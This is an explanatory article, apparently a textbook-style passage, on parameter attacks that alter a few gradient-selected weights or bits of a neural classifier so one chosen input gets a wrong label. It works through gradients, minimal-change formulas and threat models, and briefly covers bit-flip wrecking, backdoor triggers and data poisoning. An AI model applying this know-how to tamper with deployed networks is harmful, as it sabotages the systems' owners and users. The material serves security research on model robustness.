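# Changing a few gradient-selected parameters of a neural network so that one input gets a chosen label

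## What it means to change one answer of a trained classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "cat", "chicken" or "dog", or an email "spam" or "not spam". When the classifier is a neural network, its answer depends on the input and on many stored numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. Since 2017 researchers have studied attacks in which someone who can rewrite the parameters alters a few of them so that one particular input gets a particular wrong label. The attacker leaves the input unchanged, and the network labels other inputs much as before. These attacks are called fault injection attacks or weight attacks, among other names, and the term "parameter attack" covers them all.

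### A classifier with fifteen parameters

The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives a small example. The input is a greyscale image of 2 × 2 pixels, or four numbers, and there are three classes. For each class, the network multiplies each pixel by a weight, sums the products and adds another number, the bias. With four weights and one bias per class, the network has 15 parameters. The three resulting scores are called logits, and the label is the class with the largest logit. In the example, the logits are 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, so the label is chicken. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities (0.21, 0.69 and 0.10) without changing their order, so the logits are enough to determine the label.

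The same design for clothing images of 28 × 28 pixels in ten classes has 7,840 weights and 10 biases. Deep networks stack many such layers, with a simple nonlinear function between consecutive layers. ResNet18, a standard image network, has 11.2 million parameters in the version tested in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026). Deep networks still compute one logit per class and choose the class with the largest logit.

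Suppose someone wants the classifier to label the little image a cat. The image is the chosen input, chicken is its source label and cat is the target label. The margin is the logit of the source label minus that of the target label, here 2.2 − 1.0 = 1.2. The label cannot become cat while the margin is above zero. With three or more classes, a negative margin does not guarantee the label cat, because a third class might have the highest logit. The target logit must exceed every other logit, which is the full condition given in *Fault Sneaking Attack* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019). Textbooks usually measure the margin against the strongest competing class, as does *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026). In the one-input problem, the margin is measured against the class the attacker chooses.

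### One backward pass, two kinds of gradient

A gradient is the rate at which the margin changes when a weight, bias or pixel changes slightly, and in the small network it can be found without calculus. Suppose the four pixels have brightness 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5. Raising the chicken weight on the first pixel by 0.1 raises the margin by 0.1. The same increase in the second pixel's chicken weight raises the margin by 0.05, and in the third pixel's it has no effect, because that pixel is black. The gradient for a chicken weight is therefore the brightness of its pixel. The gradient for a cat weight is the same number with the opposite sign, and the gradient for a dog weight is 0. The chicken bias has a gradient of 1 and the cat bias has a gradient of -1. These are the parameter gradients. The gradient for a pixel is the chicken weight on that pixel minus the cat weight on it.

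In a deep network the calculation starts at the output and works backwards one layer at a time, which is why it goes by the name of backpropagation. Take a layer that computes Y = XW, where X is what enters the layer, W holds its weights and ℓ is the quantity under study. The course notes of Stanford CS231n give the two rules:

∂ℓ/∂W = Xᵀ · ∂ℓ/∂Y  and  ∂ℓ/∂X = ∂ℓ/∂Y · Wᵀ

At each layer, the backward pass computes two products. Both contain ∂ℓ/∂Y, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, which is already known when the pass reaches that layer. The first product is the gradient for the layer's parameters. The second is passed back to earlier layers and eventually gives the gradient for the pixels. Training needs only the parameter gradients, and a parameter attack uses the same ones. A pixel attack, which changes the input and leaves the network alone, needs the pixel gradient.

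Many methods use a loss instead of the margin. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to a given label. If that label is cat, the loss on the little image is about 1.6. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is the list of probabilities with 1 subtracted at the given label, which here is (−0.79, 0.69, 0.10). A step against this gradient raises the cat logit and lowers the other two. An attacker computes such steps the same way as in training, but uses one input and a wrong label instead of averaging over many examples with correct labels.

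### The problem stated exactly

If θ is the full list of the network's parameters and δ is the change made to them, the altered network has parameters θ + δ. The attacker looks for a small δ that gives the chosen input the target label without changing the labels of other inputs.

"Small" has at least three meanings. The L0 size of δ is the number of parameters that change, the L2 size is the Euclidean length of the change, and the L-infinity size is the largest single change. To bring the margin of the little image from 1.2 to −0.1, the gap between the two logits has to shift by 1.3. Here are three ways to do it:

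| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the cat bias by 1.3 | 1 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Raise the cat bias by 0.65, lower the chicken bias by 0.65 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Move all eight parameters that have a nonzero gradient, each in proportion to it | 8 | 0.58 | 0.26 |

Each of these changes makes the classifier label the chicken as a cat. Which one counts as smallest depends on why the attacker wants a small change. Zhao and colleagues minimise the number of parameters changed (the L0 norm) because altering many parameters in a real system is harder than altering few. They also minimise the Euclidean length of the change (the L2 norm) because a shorter change should disturb the network less.

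Keeping the other labels unchanged is difficult because every input passes through the same parameters. Altering one image, by contrast, doesn't affect how the network labels any other. The change in the first row of the table adds 1.3 to the cat logit of every image, so any image whose cat logit was less than 1.3 below the highest logit is also labeled cat.

Nobody can check all possible inputs, so methods differ in how they try to preserve the other labels. Zhao and colleagues take a set of R images, of which the first S must receive target labels and the rest must keep their own. They minimise the size of δ plus a penalty that is zero once every image in the set has its required label. The one-input problem is the case S = 1, with the remaining images serving as reference inputs. Evans and Tanner impose a stricter condition, requiring the logits of the other inputs to stay exactly the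 same. This simplifies the mathematics but can only increase the size of the δ required, since many small shifts in the logits leave a label unchanged. Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Server-Based Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, use no reference inputs. They add the squared distance between old and new parameters to the loss on the chosen inputs, and rely on the assumption that a network with similar parameters will behave similarly. This is the weakest safeguard of the three, because a small change in a sensitive direction can still change many labels.

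Researchers report two percentages, the success rate and clean accuracy. The success rate is the share of attempts in which the chosen input gets the target label. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the network labels correctly, and researchers compare it before and after the change. In *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran 1,000 separate attacks per image collection, each on a different image. They measured changes in bit flips, each of which switches one stored binary digit from 0 to 1 or back. Their one-input method succeeded every time on a ResNet-18 that stored each weight in eight bits and sorted photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It needed 7.37 flips on average, and clean accuracy fell from 69.50% to 69.41%.

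A clean accuracy figure like that is good evidence that the network as a whole still works, but weaker evidence that its labels stayed the same. Clean accuracy counts correct answers, so an altered network that gets some images newly wrong and as many newly right scores the same as before. It is also an average over varied images, so a handful of images very similar to the chosen input could all change label without noticeably affecting it.

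### Wrecking, triggers and poisoning

Much of the work on altered parameters aims to reduce a network's overall accuracy. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit Flip Attack*, looked for the few bits whose reversal reduces it most. According to the survey by Khalid, Hanif and Shafique (2021), *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks*, 13 flips were enough to make a ResNet-18 produce random output on ImageNet. Such an attack succeeds when the network becomes useless, which its owner will probably notice, but the one-input attack fails if that happens.

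Wrecking a network also takes much less knowledge than changing one answer. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) describes an attacker who can write to the stored parameters but has no data and never runs the network. The attack by Abumandour and colleagues doesn't require knowing the parameter values either. It targets the small groups of numbers, such as biases, that compressed networks keep at high precision, and can flip any bit in them. When the flips were placed ideally, the median successful run on each of ten networks needed at most 24 to reduce accuracy to chance. These results don't carry over to the one-input problem, because almost any large disturbance in the right region ruins a network, but very few disturbances change one chosen label and leave the others alone.

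A trigger attack plants a hidden response, or backdoor, in the network. The attacker alters the parameters so that any input carrying a certain pattern, such as a small square patch, gets the target label, while inputs without the patch get their usual ones. Bai and colleagues also built an attack of this kind, and on the same ResNet-18 it took only 3.4 flips on average, fewer than half the number needed for a single unaltered image. It succeeded on 95.63% of all test images with the patch added. The trigger has to work on images of every class, but it probably needs fewer flips because the attacker designs the patch together with the flips, so the patch also helps produce the target label. *On the Effect of Bit-Level Parameter Perturbations in Machine Learning* (2026) cites a report of a backdoor planted by flipping one bit in a full-precision weight. However, a trigger attacker must get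 the patch onto the input when the network is in use, which the one-input problem forbids.

Poisoning alters the training data so that training itself produces the bad parameters. Liao and colleagues argue that it is unreliable to just add the chosen input to the training set with the target label. The attacker may not know at training time which input will matter. Training also does not fit every example, so a single mislabelled one may end up as an outlier to which the finished network still gives the correct label. Swapping many labels works better but is easy to notice. Altering the parameters directly avoids these difficulties and requires no retraining, but the attacker needs access to the finished network.

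### What the attacker must know and be able to do

That access is a strong assumption. Most methods for the one-input problem assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network's structure and the value of every parameter. This knowledge would be hard to do without, because each parameter's gradient in a deep network depends on the values of many other parameters, and the size of the necessary change depends on the margin. Zhao and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows where each parameter sits in memory and can set any parameter to any value its number format allows, but does not have the training or test data. Bai and colleagues allow the attacker a small set of ordinary inputs, 128 or 512 depending on the image dataset.

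Zhao and colleagues defend their attacker as the most stringent standard for judging robustness. That is fair for measuring how fragile a network is, but it leaves open how often anyone could exploit the fragility, which depends heavily on how the attacker gets access. Someone with write access to the file that holds the network meets both big assumptions, because the file contains the parameter values and rewriting a few of them is no harder than rewriting one. Liao and colleagues consider this situation, in which a customer trains and runs a model on a cloud service and the attacker is an insider there, an intruder, or both working together.

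An attacker who can only disturb the memory from outside does not fully control how many bits flip or where, according to *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025). This contradicts Zhao and colleagues and Bai and colleagues, who both assume that existing techniques can flip any chosen bit. Abumandour and colleagues estimate that in memory where only 0.01 bits per million can flip at all, an attacker who has searched one gibibyte has about a 0.26% chance of placing a flip on one exact bit. Such memory is at the hard end of the range; they cite a median of 33 flippable bits per million across 40 memory modules. They also point out the assumption that the parameters stay the same between the calculation and the attack. If the owner keeps training the network on new data, a list of bits computed last week may no longer be correct.

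### Origin

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2017) introduced the problem in *Fault injection attack on deep neural network*, presented at the computer-aided design conference ICCAD, and proposed two methods. The single bias attack raises the target label's bias in the output layer, as in the first row of the table above. Khalid and colleagues describe it as a method for cases where stealth does not matter. It can also change a bias deeper inside the network, but according to *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021), this works only with the nonlinear function ReLU and requires a severe change to the bias. The gradient descent attack (GDA), meant for cases where stealth matters, changes parameters by following their gradients and then discards most of the changes. *SNIFF* (2020) compares it to the fast gradient sign method, a standard pixel attack, but applied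 to the network's parameters instead of its input.

Liu and colleagues tested both methods on two sets of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They worked entirely in software, changing the network's parameters and recording the new outputs. *DeepLaser* (2018) remarked a year later that whether anyone could produce the same changes in a physical device was still an open problem.

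## How gradients show which parameters move one prediction

Both methods that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2017 depend on finding parameters that strongly affect the chosen input's margin. One backward pass computes the gradient for every parameter, so an attacker can rank millions of parameters with about as much computation as one training step on one image.

### The gradient of a single weight

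Unit j of a layer computes uⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢaᵢ + bⱼ, where the aᵢ are the activations entering the layer, the wⱼᵢ are the unit's weights and bⱼ is its bias. A nonlinear function φ then turns uⱼ into the activation φ(uⱼ), which enters the next layer. Many image networks use ReLU as φ, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

A change in wⱼᵢ affects the margin m only through uⱼ. If the weight grows by a small amount h, uⱼ grows by h·aᵢ, and the margin changes by h·aᵢ times its sensitivity to uⱼ. This is the chain rule:

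∂m/∂wⱼᵢ = aᵢ · ∂m/∂uⱼ  and  ∂m/∂bⱼ = ∂m/∂uⱼ

The forward pass supplies the activation aᵢ. The sensitivity comes from the next layer, whose units k receive φ(uⱼ) through the weights wₖⱼ:

∂m/∂uⱼ = φ′(uⱼ) · Σₖ wₖⱼ · ∂m/∂uₖ

With ReLU, φ′ is 1 for an active unit (uⱼ above zero) and 0 for an inactive one. A convolutional layer uses the same weight at many places in the image, so the weight's gradient is the sum of the products over those places.

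The calculation starts at the last layer, where the u's are the logits. The margin's sensitivity is 1 to the source logit, −1 to the target logit and 0 to the rest. The activations entering the last layer are called features, and they have the same role as the pixels in the fifteen-parameter classifier. The gradient is the feature for a source-class weight and minus the feature for a target-class weight, and the two biases again have gradients of 1 and −1. A ResNet-18 with 1,000 classes has 512 features and 512,000 last-layer weights, of which at most 1,024 affect any one margin. In *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, an earlier paper on their one-input method, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021) change only these weights.

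To apply the rule to a deeper network, suppose the small chicken image passes through a hidden layer of two ReLU units, A and B, before the output.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| u | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Activation | 2.0 | 0 |
| Weight to chicken logit | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Weight to cat logit | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The chicken and cat biases are both 0.4, so the logits are 2.2 and 1.0 as before, and the dog logit stays at 0.3 whatever the two units output. The gradient is 2 for the chicken weight on A and −2 for the cat weight on A. For A's own bias it is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and for A's weight on each of the four pixels it is 0.6 times that pixel's brightness. The gradient is zero for B's bias and for every weight into or out of B.

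Alam, Bag and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks for Security-Critical Applications*, derived how far a single parameter must move before the answer changes. They studied a network with one hidden layer that computes a step of the AES cipher. For an output bias, the threshold is the gap between the two logits. For a last-layer weight, it is the gap divided by the feature the weight multiplies. For a hidden bias, it is the gap divided by the difference between the unit's outgoing weights to the two classes. In the example, these thresholds are 1.2, 0.6 and 2.0. Each is the gap divided by its gradient with respect to the parameter. For a first-layer weight, the chain rule adds the input to the divisor as a factor. The printed formula has the weight's old value in place of the input, probably by mistake.

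### The best k parameters to change

Let gᵢ be the derivative of the margin with respect to parameter i, and let δᵢ be the change made to that parameter. For small δᵢ, the margin changes by approximately Σ gᵢδᵢ. The linearised problem uses this sum as the exact change.

Suppose the attacker may change at most k parameters, each by at most ε. If S is the set of changed parameters, the fall in the margin is

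−Σ gᵢδᵢ ≤ Σ |gᵢ||δᵢ| ≤ ε Σ |gᵢ|, with each sum taken over S.

The final sum is largest when S contains the k parameters with the largest gradient magnitudes. The linearised margin falls by exactly this bound when every parameter in S moves by the full ε against the sign of its gradient. No other change within the limits lowers it further, which proves the rule.

If the Euclidean length of the change is limited to ρ instead, the largest possible fall for a given S is ρ√(Σ gᵢ²), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The same k parameters maximise this fall, but each now moves in proportion to its gradient, with δᵢ = −ρgᵢ/√(Σ gᵢ²).

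In the example with k = 2, the best parameters to change are the chicken and cat weights on feature A. Moving the margin from 1.2 to −0.1 requires changing each weight by 0.325, half the change each of the two output biases would need. The weights rank above the biases because A is 2, but the biases would rank higher if A were below 1.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) published the general form of this rule in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*. They limit the Lp norm of the change and move each selected parameter in proportion to |gᵢ| raised to the power 1/(p − 1). For the L2 norm, the step sizes are proportional to the gradient magnitudes, and as p grows toward the L-infinity case, they approach equal size. Their goal was to raise a network's average loss, but the algebra is the same for one margin.

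They also proved that random changes have a much smaller first-order effect on average than gradient-based changes of the same length, because a random direction in a network with many parameters is almost at right angles to the gradient. By their formula, a random change to all 11.2 million parameters of a ResNet18 has on average about 0.024% of the first-order effect of a gradient-based change of the same length. They found the same pattern in experiments on overall accuracy. When they moved every parameter of a ResNet-34 by at most 0.001 along the gradient, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 72.5% to 22.2%, while random changes with the same limit had no visible effect. When they changed only 100 parameters by at most 1 each, the gradient-based choice cut accuracy to 0.1%, while a random choice again had no measurable effect.

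### Margin, probability or cross-entropy

An attacker could follow the gradient of the margin, of the target label's probability p, or of the cross-entropy −log p. Zhao and colleagues use logits because one class usually dominates a well-trained network's probabilities, which makes the probabilities less useful in the computation. Suppose the source logit is 20 above the target logit and all others are far below. The target probability is then about 2 × 10⁻⁹. If the target logit rises by a small amount h, the margin falls by h, but the probability has saturated and rises by only about 2 × 10⁻⁹ · h. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which the softmax output equals 1 and the gradients are zero. The usual remedy is to differentiate the logits.

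Cross-entropy towards the wrong label largely avoids this problem, because the logarithm cancels the small factor. Its gradient is p − 1 for the target logit, about −1 here, and about 1 for the source logit, which nearly matches the margin's gradient. The cross-entropy gradient approaches zero only as p approaches 1, by which time the label has already changed. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) treats this as a defect in pixel attacks that must also work on other networks, because it stops the margin from becoming more negative. It matters less when the goal is the smallest parameter change, which doesn't require a large negative margin.

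For a single input, the choice also has little effect on the ranking. The gradients of p and −log p point in opposite directions, so they rank the same parameters highest unless rounding turns them into zeros. *MMA Training* (2018) shows that the cross-entropy gradient is proportional to the gradient of a smoothed margin, in which every competing logit counts but larger ones count more. On the little image, the cross-entropy gradient for cat, chicken and dog is (−0.79, 0.69, 0.10), which is 0.79 times (−1, 0.87, 0.13). The margin's gradient is (−1, 1, 0). Following cross-entropy therefore also changes some dog weights, which is a drawback if the aim is to change few parameters. The gradient's scale matters when the attacker adds gradients from several inputs, because an input with a saturated probability contributes almost nothing.

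Logits also show how far a change has overshot. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) tracked 1,000 attacks that changed pixels and found that the highest logit kept rising after its softmax output had levelled off. The margin is linear in the last layer's parameters, so the linear prediction is exact if only those parameters change.

The plain margin does not rule out a win by a third class, so Zhao and colleagues use a loss that compares the target logit with the highest other logit. *MMA Training* found a loss of this type unstable during training, because its gradient jumps whenever a different class becomes the highest. Bai and colleagues instead use a fixed threshold, which is the highest logit in the unaltered network, excluding the source's. Their loss reaches zero once the target logit is above the threshold and the source logit is below it, each by a set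 amount. No third class can then win, because they change no other class's weights.

### The single bias attack

The target label's output bias has a margin gradient of −1 for every input and every network of this kind, because it is added directly to the target logit. A weight's effect depends on the size of the feature it multiplies, and a hidden parameter's effect depends on all the layers after it. *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2021) traces the single bias attack to Liu and colleagues' observation that some parameters control the output linearly. The attacker doesn't need to search for the right change, since any increase larger than the gap between the target logit and the highest logit is enough. In the simulations compared in *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, this attack changes one parameter, while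 GDA changes on the order of 1,000.

Changing a last-layer bias shifts that class's score by the same amount for every image. If one image must change from chicken to cat and another from cat to chicken, no setting of the biases can satisfy both, because the first requires the cat bias to rise relative to the chicken bias and the second requires it to fall. When Zhao and colleagues changed only last-layer biases on handwritten digits, they succeeded every time with one or two images and never with four or eight. For one image, they changed two biases, compared with 236 parameters when they changed only weights.

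Even a bias with high leverage may fail to change the label if the margins are large compared with the values the bias can take. Alam and colleagues tried every possible faulty value of each parameter in their cipher network, one parameter at a time, and no change to an output bias altered any answer. Of about 264 million combinations across all parameters and inputs, 6,978 gave a wrong answer, and nearly all of those involved last-layer weights.

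### Where the ranking misleads

The selection rule is exact for the linearised problem, but a real network is linear only over limited ranges. In the example, B's bias has a gradient of zero because B is inactive. Raising it by 0.4 has no effect, but each further increase of 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.12, so a total increase of 1.5 brings the margin to −0.12 and changes the label to cat. A's bias has a gradient of 0.6 and ranks higher, yet it cannot produce the target label on its own. Lowering it by 2.0 switches A off and brings the margin to exactly zero. Lowering it further has no effect, and raising it increases the margin. A parameter with a zero gradient can therefore still be useful, except in the last layer, where changing a weight on a zero feature has no effect on the chosen input as long as the feature stays at zero.

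Changes in different layers also interact. Lowering A's bias by 1 should reduce the margin by 0.6, and so should lowering the chicken weight on A by 0.3. Together they should bring the margin to zero, but it only falls to 0.3 because the smaller activation reduces the effect of the weight change. In the Taylor expansion, this interaction is part of the second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Sun and colleagues prove that the gradient-based change approaches the best possible one as the step shrinks, with an error that grows with the curvature and falls as the gradient gets longer. Their proof assumes that the loss is smooth and convex near the current parameters, which fails if a step switches a ReLU unit on or off.

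One remedy is to use gradients only to shortlist candidate changes. Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, describe how Rakin, He and Fan do this in an attack that wrecks a network's accuracy. The attacker finds the bit with the largest gradient in each layer, measures the true loss after flipping each of these bits separately, and keeps the flip that increases the loss most. The attacker repeats the search after every flip kept, so the gradients are always those of the current network.

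Gradients also depend on the scale at which a network stores its parameters. If someone divides A's incoming weights and bias by 10 and multiplies its outgoing weights by 10, every input gets the same logits as before. But the gradient for the chicken weight on A falls from 2 to 0.2, while the gradient for A's bias rises from 0.6 to 6 and becomes the largest. The rule still gives the right choice for a fixed limit ε, since the limit applies to the stored numbers. The ranking therefore does not measure how important each parameter is to the network's function. This rescaling does not change the product of a parameter's gradient and its value, which is 1.8 for the chicken weight in both versions. The product suits an attack that reverses a weight's sign, because the change is then twice the weight's value.

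The largest gradients may also belong to parameters that matter to every input, most clearly output biases. Sun and colleagues found that normalisation layers, which rescale activations throughout a network, were the most sensitive part of a ResNet-34, probably because a slight change there disturbs all later layers. A ranking based only on the chosen input does not separate these parameters from ones that matter mainly to that input, so an attacker who wants other inputs to keep their labels also has to account for the harm to reference inputs.

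### Saliency maps for explaining and repairing errors

Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, rank parameters for the opposite purpose, to find those responsible when the network already gets an image wrong. For each parameter, they compute the loss on that image using the correct label and take the absolute value of its gradient with respect to the parameter. They then average these values over each convolutional filter, a small group of weights that responds to one visual pattern.

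The raw averages are largest in the early layers. Levin and colleagues suggest this is because early filters respond to edges and textures found in most images, early layers have fewer filters, so each one handles more of the processing, and effects accumulate through the network. To remove this general sensitivity, they subtract each filter's mean over a validation set and divide by its standard deviation. A high score then means that a filter matters more for this image than it usually does. After this step, the deeper layers stand out for misclassified images.

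On ImageNet validation images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, setting the 100 highest-scoring filters to zero reduced confidence in the wrong label by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for random filters. Setting around 30 filters to zero corrected the largest share of images, 12%. Modest results are expected because taking absolute values discards the direction in which each parameter should move, so setting a filter to zero may move it the wrong way.

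Using the direction worked much better. Levin and colleagues took one gradient step on a single misclassified image and updated only the 150 highest-scoring filters, about 0.6% of the total. This corrected as large a share of images as updating the whole network. The computation is the same as in a parameter attack, except that the target is the correct label. The step also corrected other misclassified images with similar filter scores, often ones where the network confused the same two classes, such as two breeds of large white dog. This spread helps someone repairing a network, but it suggests that an attacker who changes one image's label is most likely to also change the labels of images that rely on the same filters.

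The scores can also help explain an error. In one example, the network labelled a great white shark a killer whale. Levin and colleagues highlighted the pixels that drove the ten highest-scoring filters, including those of a seal and a boat. Covering the seal alone did not correct the label, but covering all the highlighted areas did. When they pasted the highlighted region into 40 other shark images, the probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75 percentage points on average.

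### Selection without gradients

An attacker can also find useful parameters by trial and error. Dumford and Scheirer (2018), in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, attacked a face verification system, which accepts or rejects a person's claim to be a particular enrolled user. They wanted it to accept an impostor's unaltered face as a chosen user's. Their search picks a random subset of one layer's weights, adds random amounts to them and tests each altered network on a set of images. It keeps the version that accepts the impostor most often without losing more than 1.5 percentage points of accuracy elsewhere, then repeats with a new subset.

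They tried 150 pairs of impostor and target on a ResNet-50, with 300 to 400 trials per pair, each changing 1% of the weights in the first convolutional layer. They called a result "plausible" if the altered network accepted more than 15% of the impostor's images and kept its accuracy on other inputs within 1.5 points of the original, and 38% of pairs were plausible. A "successful" result required at least 40% acceptance, so the network could still reject up to 60% of the impostor's images. 15% of pairs were successful, and a few reached 75% acceptance. These figures are not comparable with a success rate for one chosen input, because the altered network must accept many different photographs of the same person.

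The search was also slow. Each trial required a test on about 10,000 images, and a couple of hundred trials took 12 to 18 hours on graphics processors. Restricting the search to a small layer probably made it feasible. The first layer of a standard ResNet-50 has 9,408 weights, so each trial changed about 94. By Sun and colleagues' formula, a random direction among 94 parameters has on average about 8% of the first-order effect of the best direction, compared with 0.024% among 11.2 million parameters. The formula is only a rough guide here because the steps were large, but it may explain why random search can work on a small layer and would be very unlikely to work over a whole network.

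The sign-bit attack in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* reverses the signs of the largest weights in the first ten layers, at most one from each convolutional filter, without using gradients or trials. Two flips reduced a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by 99.8%, whereas for many networks even 100,000 random sign flips did not consistently lower accuracy. A weight's position matters as well as its size. In ShuffleNetV2, whose largest weights are in late layers, flipping the largest weight overall reduced accuracy by 0.13%, but flipping the largest in the first ten layers reduced it by 93.9%.

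The paper justifies ignoring the gradient by noting that training drives the gradient of the average loss close to zero. Curvature then dominates, and reversing the sign of a weight θᵢ raises the loss by about 2θᵢ²Hᵢᵢ, where Hᵢᵢ is the loss's second derivative for that weight. If curvature is similar across a layer, reversing the largest weights raises the loss the most. This argument does not apply to the margin of one input, because training does not drive the margin's gradient to zero. Its entries for the two output biases are always 1 and −1. Weight size and position are also the same for every input and label, so a ranking based only on them cannot identify the parameters that would change one particular input's label from chicken to cat.

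## The smallest change that reaches the chosen label

Gradients show which parameters affect the margin most, but not how far they must move. That distance depends on the margin and on the activations that the changed weights multiply. Evans and Tanner give an exact formula for the single-layer change with the smallest L2 norm.

### An exact formula for one layer

Let W be the layer's weight matrix and z the activations that the chosen input sends into it, so the layer computes Wz. The earlier layers stay as they are, so z is fixed. To shift the layer's output by s, a change ΔW must satisfy ΔW z = s. Many matrices do this, and the shortest is

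ΔW = s z⁺ = s zᵀ/‖z‖², with length ‖s‖/‖z‖.

Here z⁺ is the pseudoinverse of z, which takes the place of an inverse for matrices that have none. When z is a single column, z⁺ = zᵀ/‖z‖².

The proof uses Pythagoras's theorem. Every solution equals the formula's solution plus a matrix Q with Qz = 0. Each row of the formula's solution is a multiple of z, and each row of Q is perpendicular to z. The squared length of the sum is therefore ‖s‖²/‖z‖² + ‖Q‖², which is smallest when Q is zero.

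In the last layer, the output is the list of logits and z is the feature vector. To bring a margin m to zero, the shortest shift lowers the source logit by m/2 and raises the target logit by m/2. Its length is √(m²/4 + m²/4) = m/√2. Dividing by the length of the feature vector gives the shortest change to the weights:

‖ΔW‖ = m / (√2 ‖z‖).

If we treat the bias as a weight on an extra feature equal to 1, the formula gives a length of 0.58 for the fifteen-parameter classifier, the same as we found earlier.

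The formula assumes that the target is the runner-up, the class with the second-highest logit. Otherwise, a third class may still have the highest logit when the source and target logits meet. Suppose the logits are 2.2, 2.0 and 0.3, and the target is the last class. A shift of length 1.34 brings the source and target logits together at 1.25, but the second class is still higher, at 2.0. The shortest shift that ties the target for the highest logit has length 1.48 and brings all three logits to 1.5.

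For a hidden layer, s is the difference between the layer's current output and an output that would produce the desired logits. Finding that output requires working backwards through the later layers, so the theorem assumes they are invertible near the current output.

### A lower bound for changes in any layers

Evans and Tanner also prove a bound that does not need this assumption and covers changes in several layers at once. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that a parameter change of length d never moves the logits by more than Ld. For the label to change, the fall in the source logit and the rise in the winning logit must together be at least the margin. If a and b are those two movements, then a + b ≤ √2 · √(a² + b²), and √(a² + b²) is at most the length of the whole logit shift. Any parameter change δ that alters the label therefore satisfies

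m ≤ √2 L ‖δ‖, or ‖δ‖ ≥ m / (√2 L).

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves the same relation between the margin and the logit shift for altered images. It points out that limiting each of the two logits separately would give a weaker bound, with a factor of 2 instead of √2. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that, for pixel changes, the same kind of argument gives a radius within which no change to the input can alter the label.

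If only the last layer's weights change, the logits move by ΔW z, whose length is at most ‖ΔW‖‖z‖. The Lipschitz constant is therefore ‖z‖, and the lower bound becomes m/(√2‖z‖). The change in the previous formula has exactly this length, so neither the bound nor that change can be improved.

The theorem also covers other measures of size. For the L1 size, which is the sum of the absolute changes, the factor √2 becomes 1 and the last layer's constant is the largest feature. The smallest L1 size is therefore m divided by the largest feature, and the attacker can achieve it by changing a single weight. For the L-infinity size, the factor is 2 and the constant is the sum of the features, if none is negative. The smallest L-infinity size is therefore m divided by twice that sum, and the attacker achieves it by changing every useful weight of both classes by the same amount.

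### A worked example

Suppose the chosen input has features (4, 2, 1, 0) and the target is the runner-up, trailing the top label by a margin of 2. An attacker could reach a tie by raising the target's bias by 2, or its weight on the first feature by 0.5, because 0.5 × 4 = 2.

The shortest change to the weights has length 2/(√2 × 4.58), or about 0.31. It raises the target's four weights by 0.190, 0.095, 0.048 and 0, which are the features divided by 21, and lowers the source's weights by the same amounts. The target's logit then rises by 1 and the source's falls by 1. Changing the two biases as well would reduce the length only slightly, to 0.30.

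All three changes also affect other inputs. For two of those inputs, the last two columns of the table show how much the target's score rises relative to the source's.

| Change | Parameters changed | L2 size | Shift for (4, 0, 0, 3) | Shift for (0, 2, 4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the target's bias by 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 2 | 2 |
| Raise the target's first weight by 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0 |
| Spread over both classes' weights | 6 | 0.31 | 1.52 | 0.76 |

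The bias change shifts every input by 2. The single-weight change shifts an input by half its first feature, so it shifts (4, 0, 0, 3) by 2 and (0, 2, 4, 1) by 0. The spread change shifts an input with features z′ by m(z · z′)/‖z‖², which depends on how much its features overlap with the chosen input's features z. For the same two inputs, z · z′ is 16 and 8, so the shifts are 2 × 16/21 and 2 × 8/21. ReLU features are never negative, so none of these changes can move any input away from the target.

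Whether a few large changes or many small ones do less harm depends on the margins of the other inputs. Suppose two other inputs have the source label, with margins of 1.8 and 0.5 over the target. The single-weight change flips the label of only the first, the spread change flips only the second, and the bias change flips both. Among weight changes that close the same margin, the spread change has the smallest worst-case shift over all feature vectors of a given length.

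An attacker can also keep the logits of the reference inputs fixed. In the general formula, z becomes a matrix with one column per input, and the desired shift is zero for every reference input. Fixing the logits of (4, 0, 0, 3) increases the length of the smallest change from 0.31 to 0.43, and fixing those of both reference inputs increases it to 0.47. The length grows because the change can only use the part of the chosen input's feature vector that is orthogonal to the reference inputs' feature vectors. With 512 features, as in a ResNet-18, a change to the last layer's weights can move the chosen input's logits while fixing those of at most 511 reference inputs with linearly independent feature vectors.

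### Stopping just past zero

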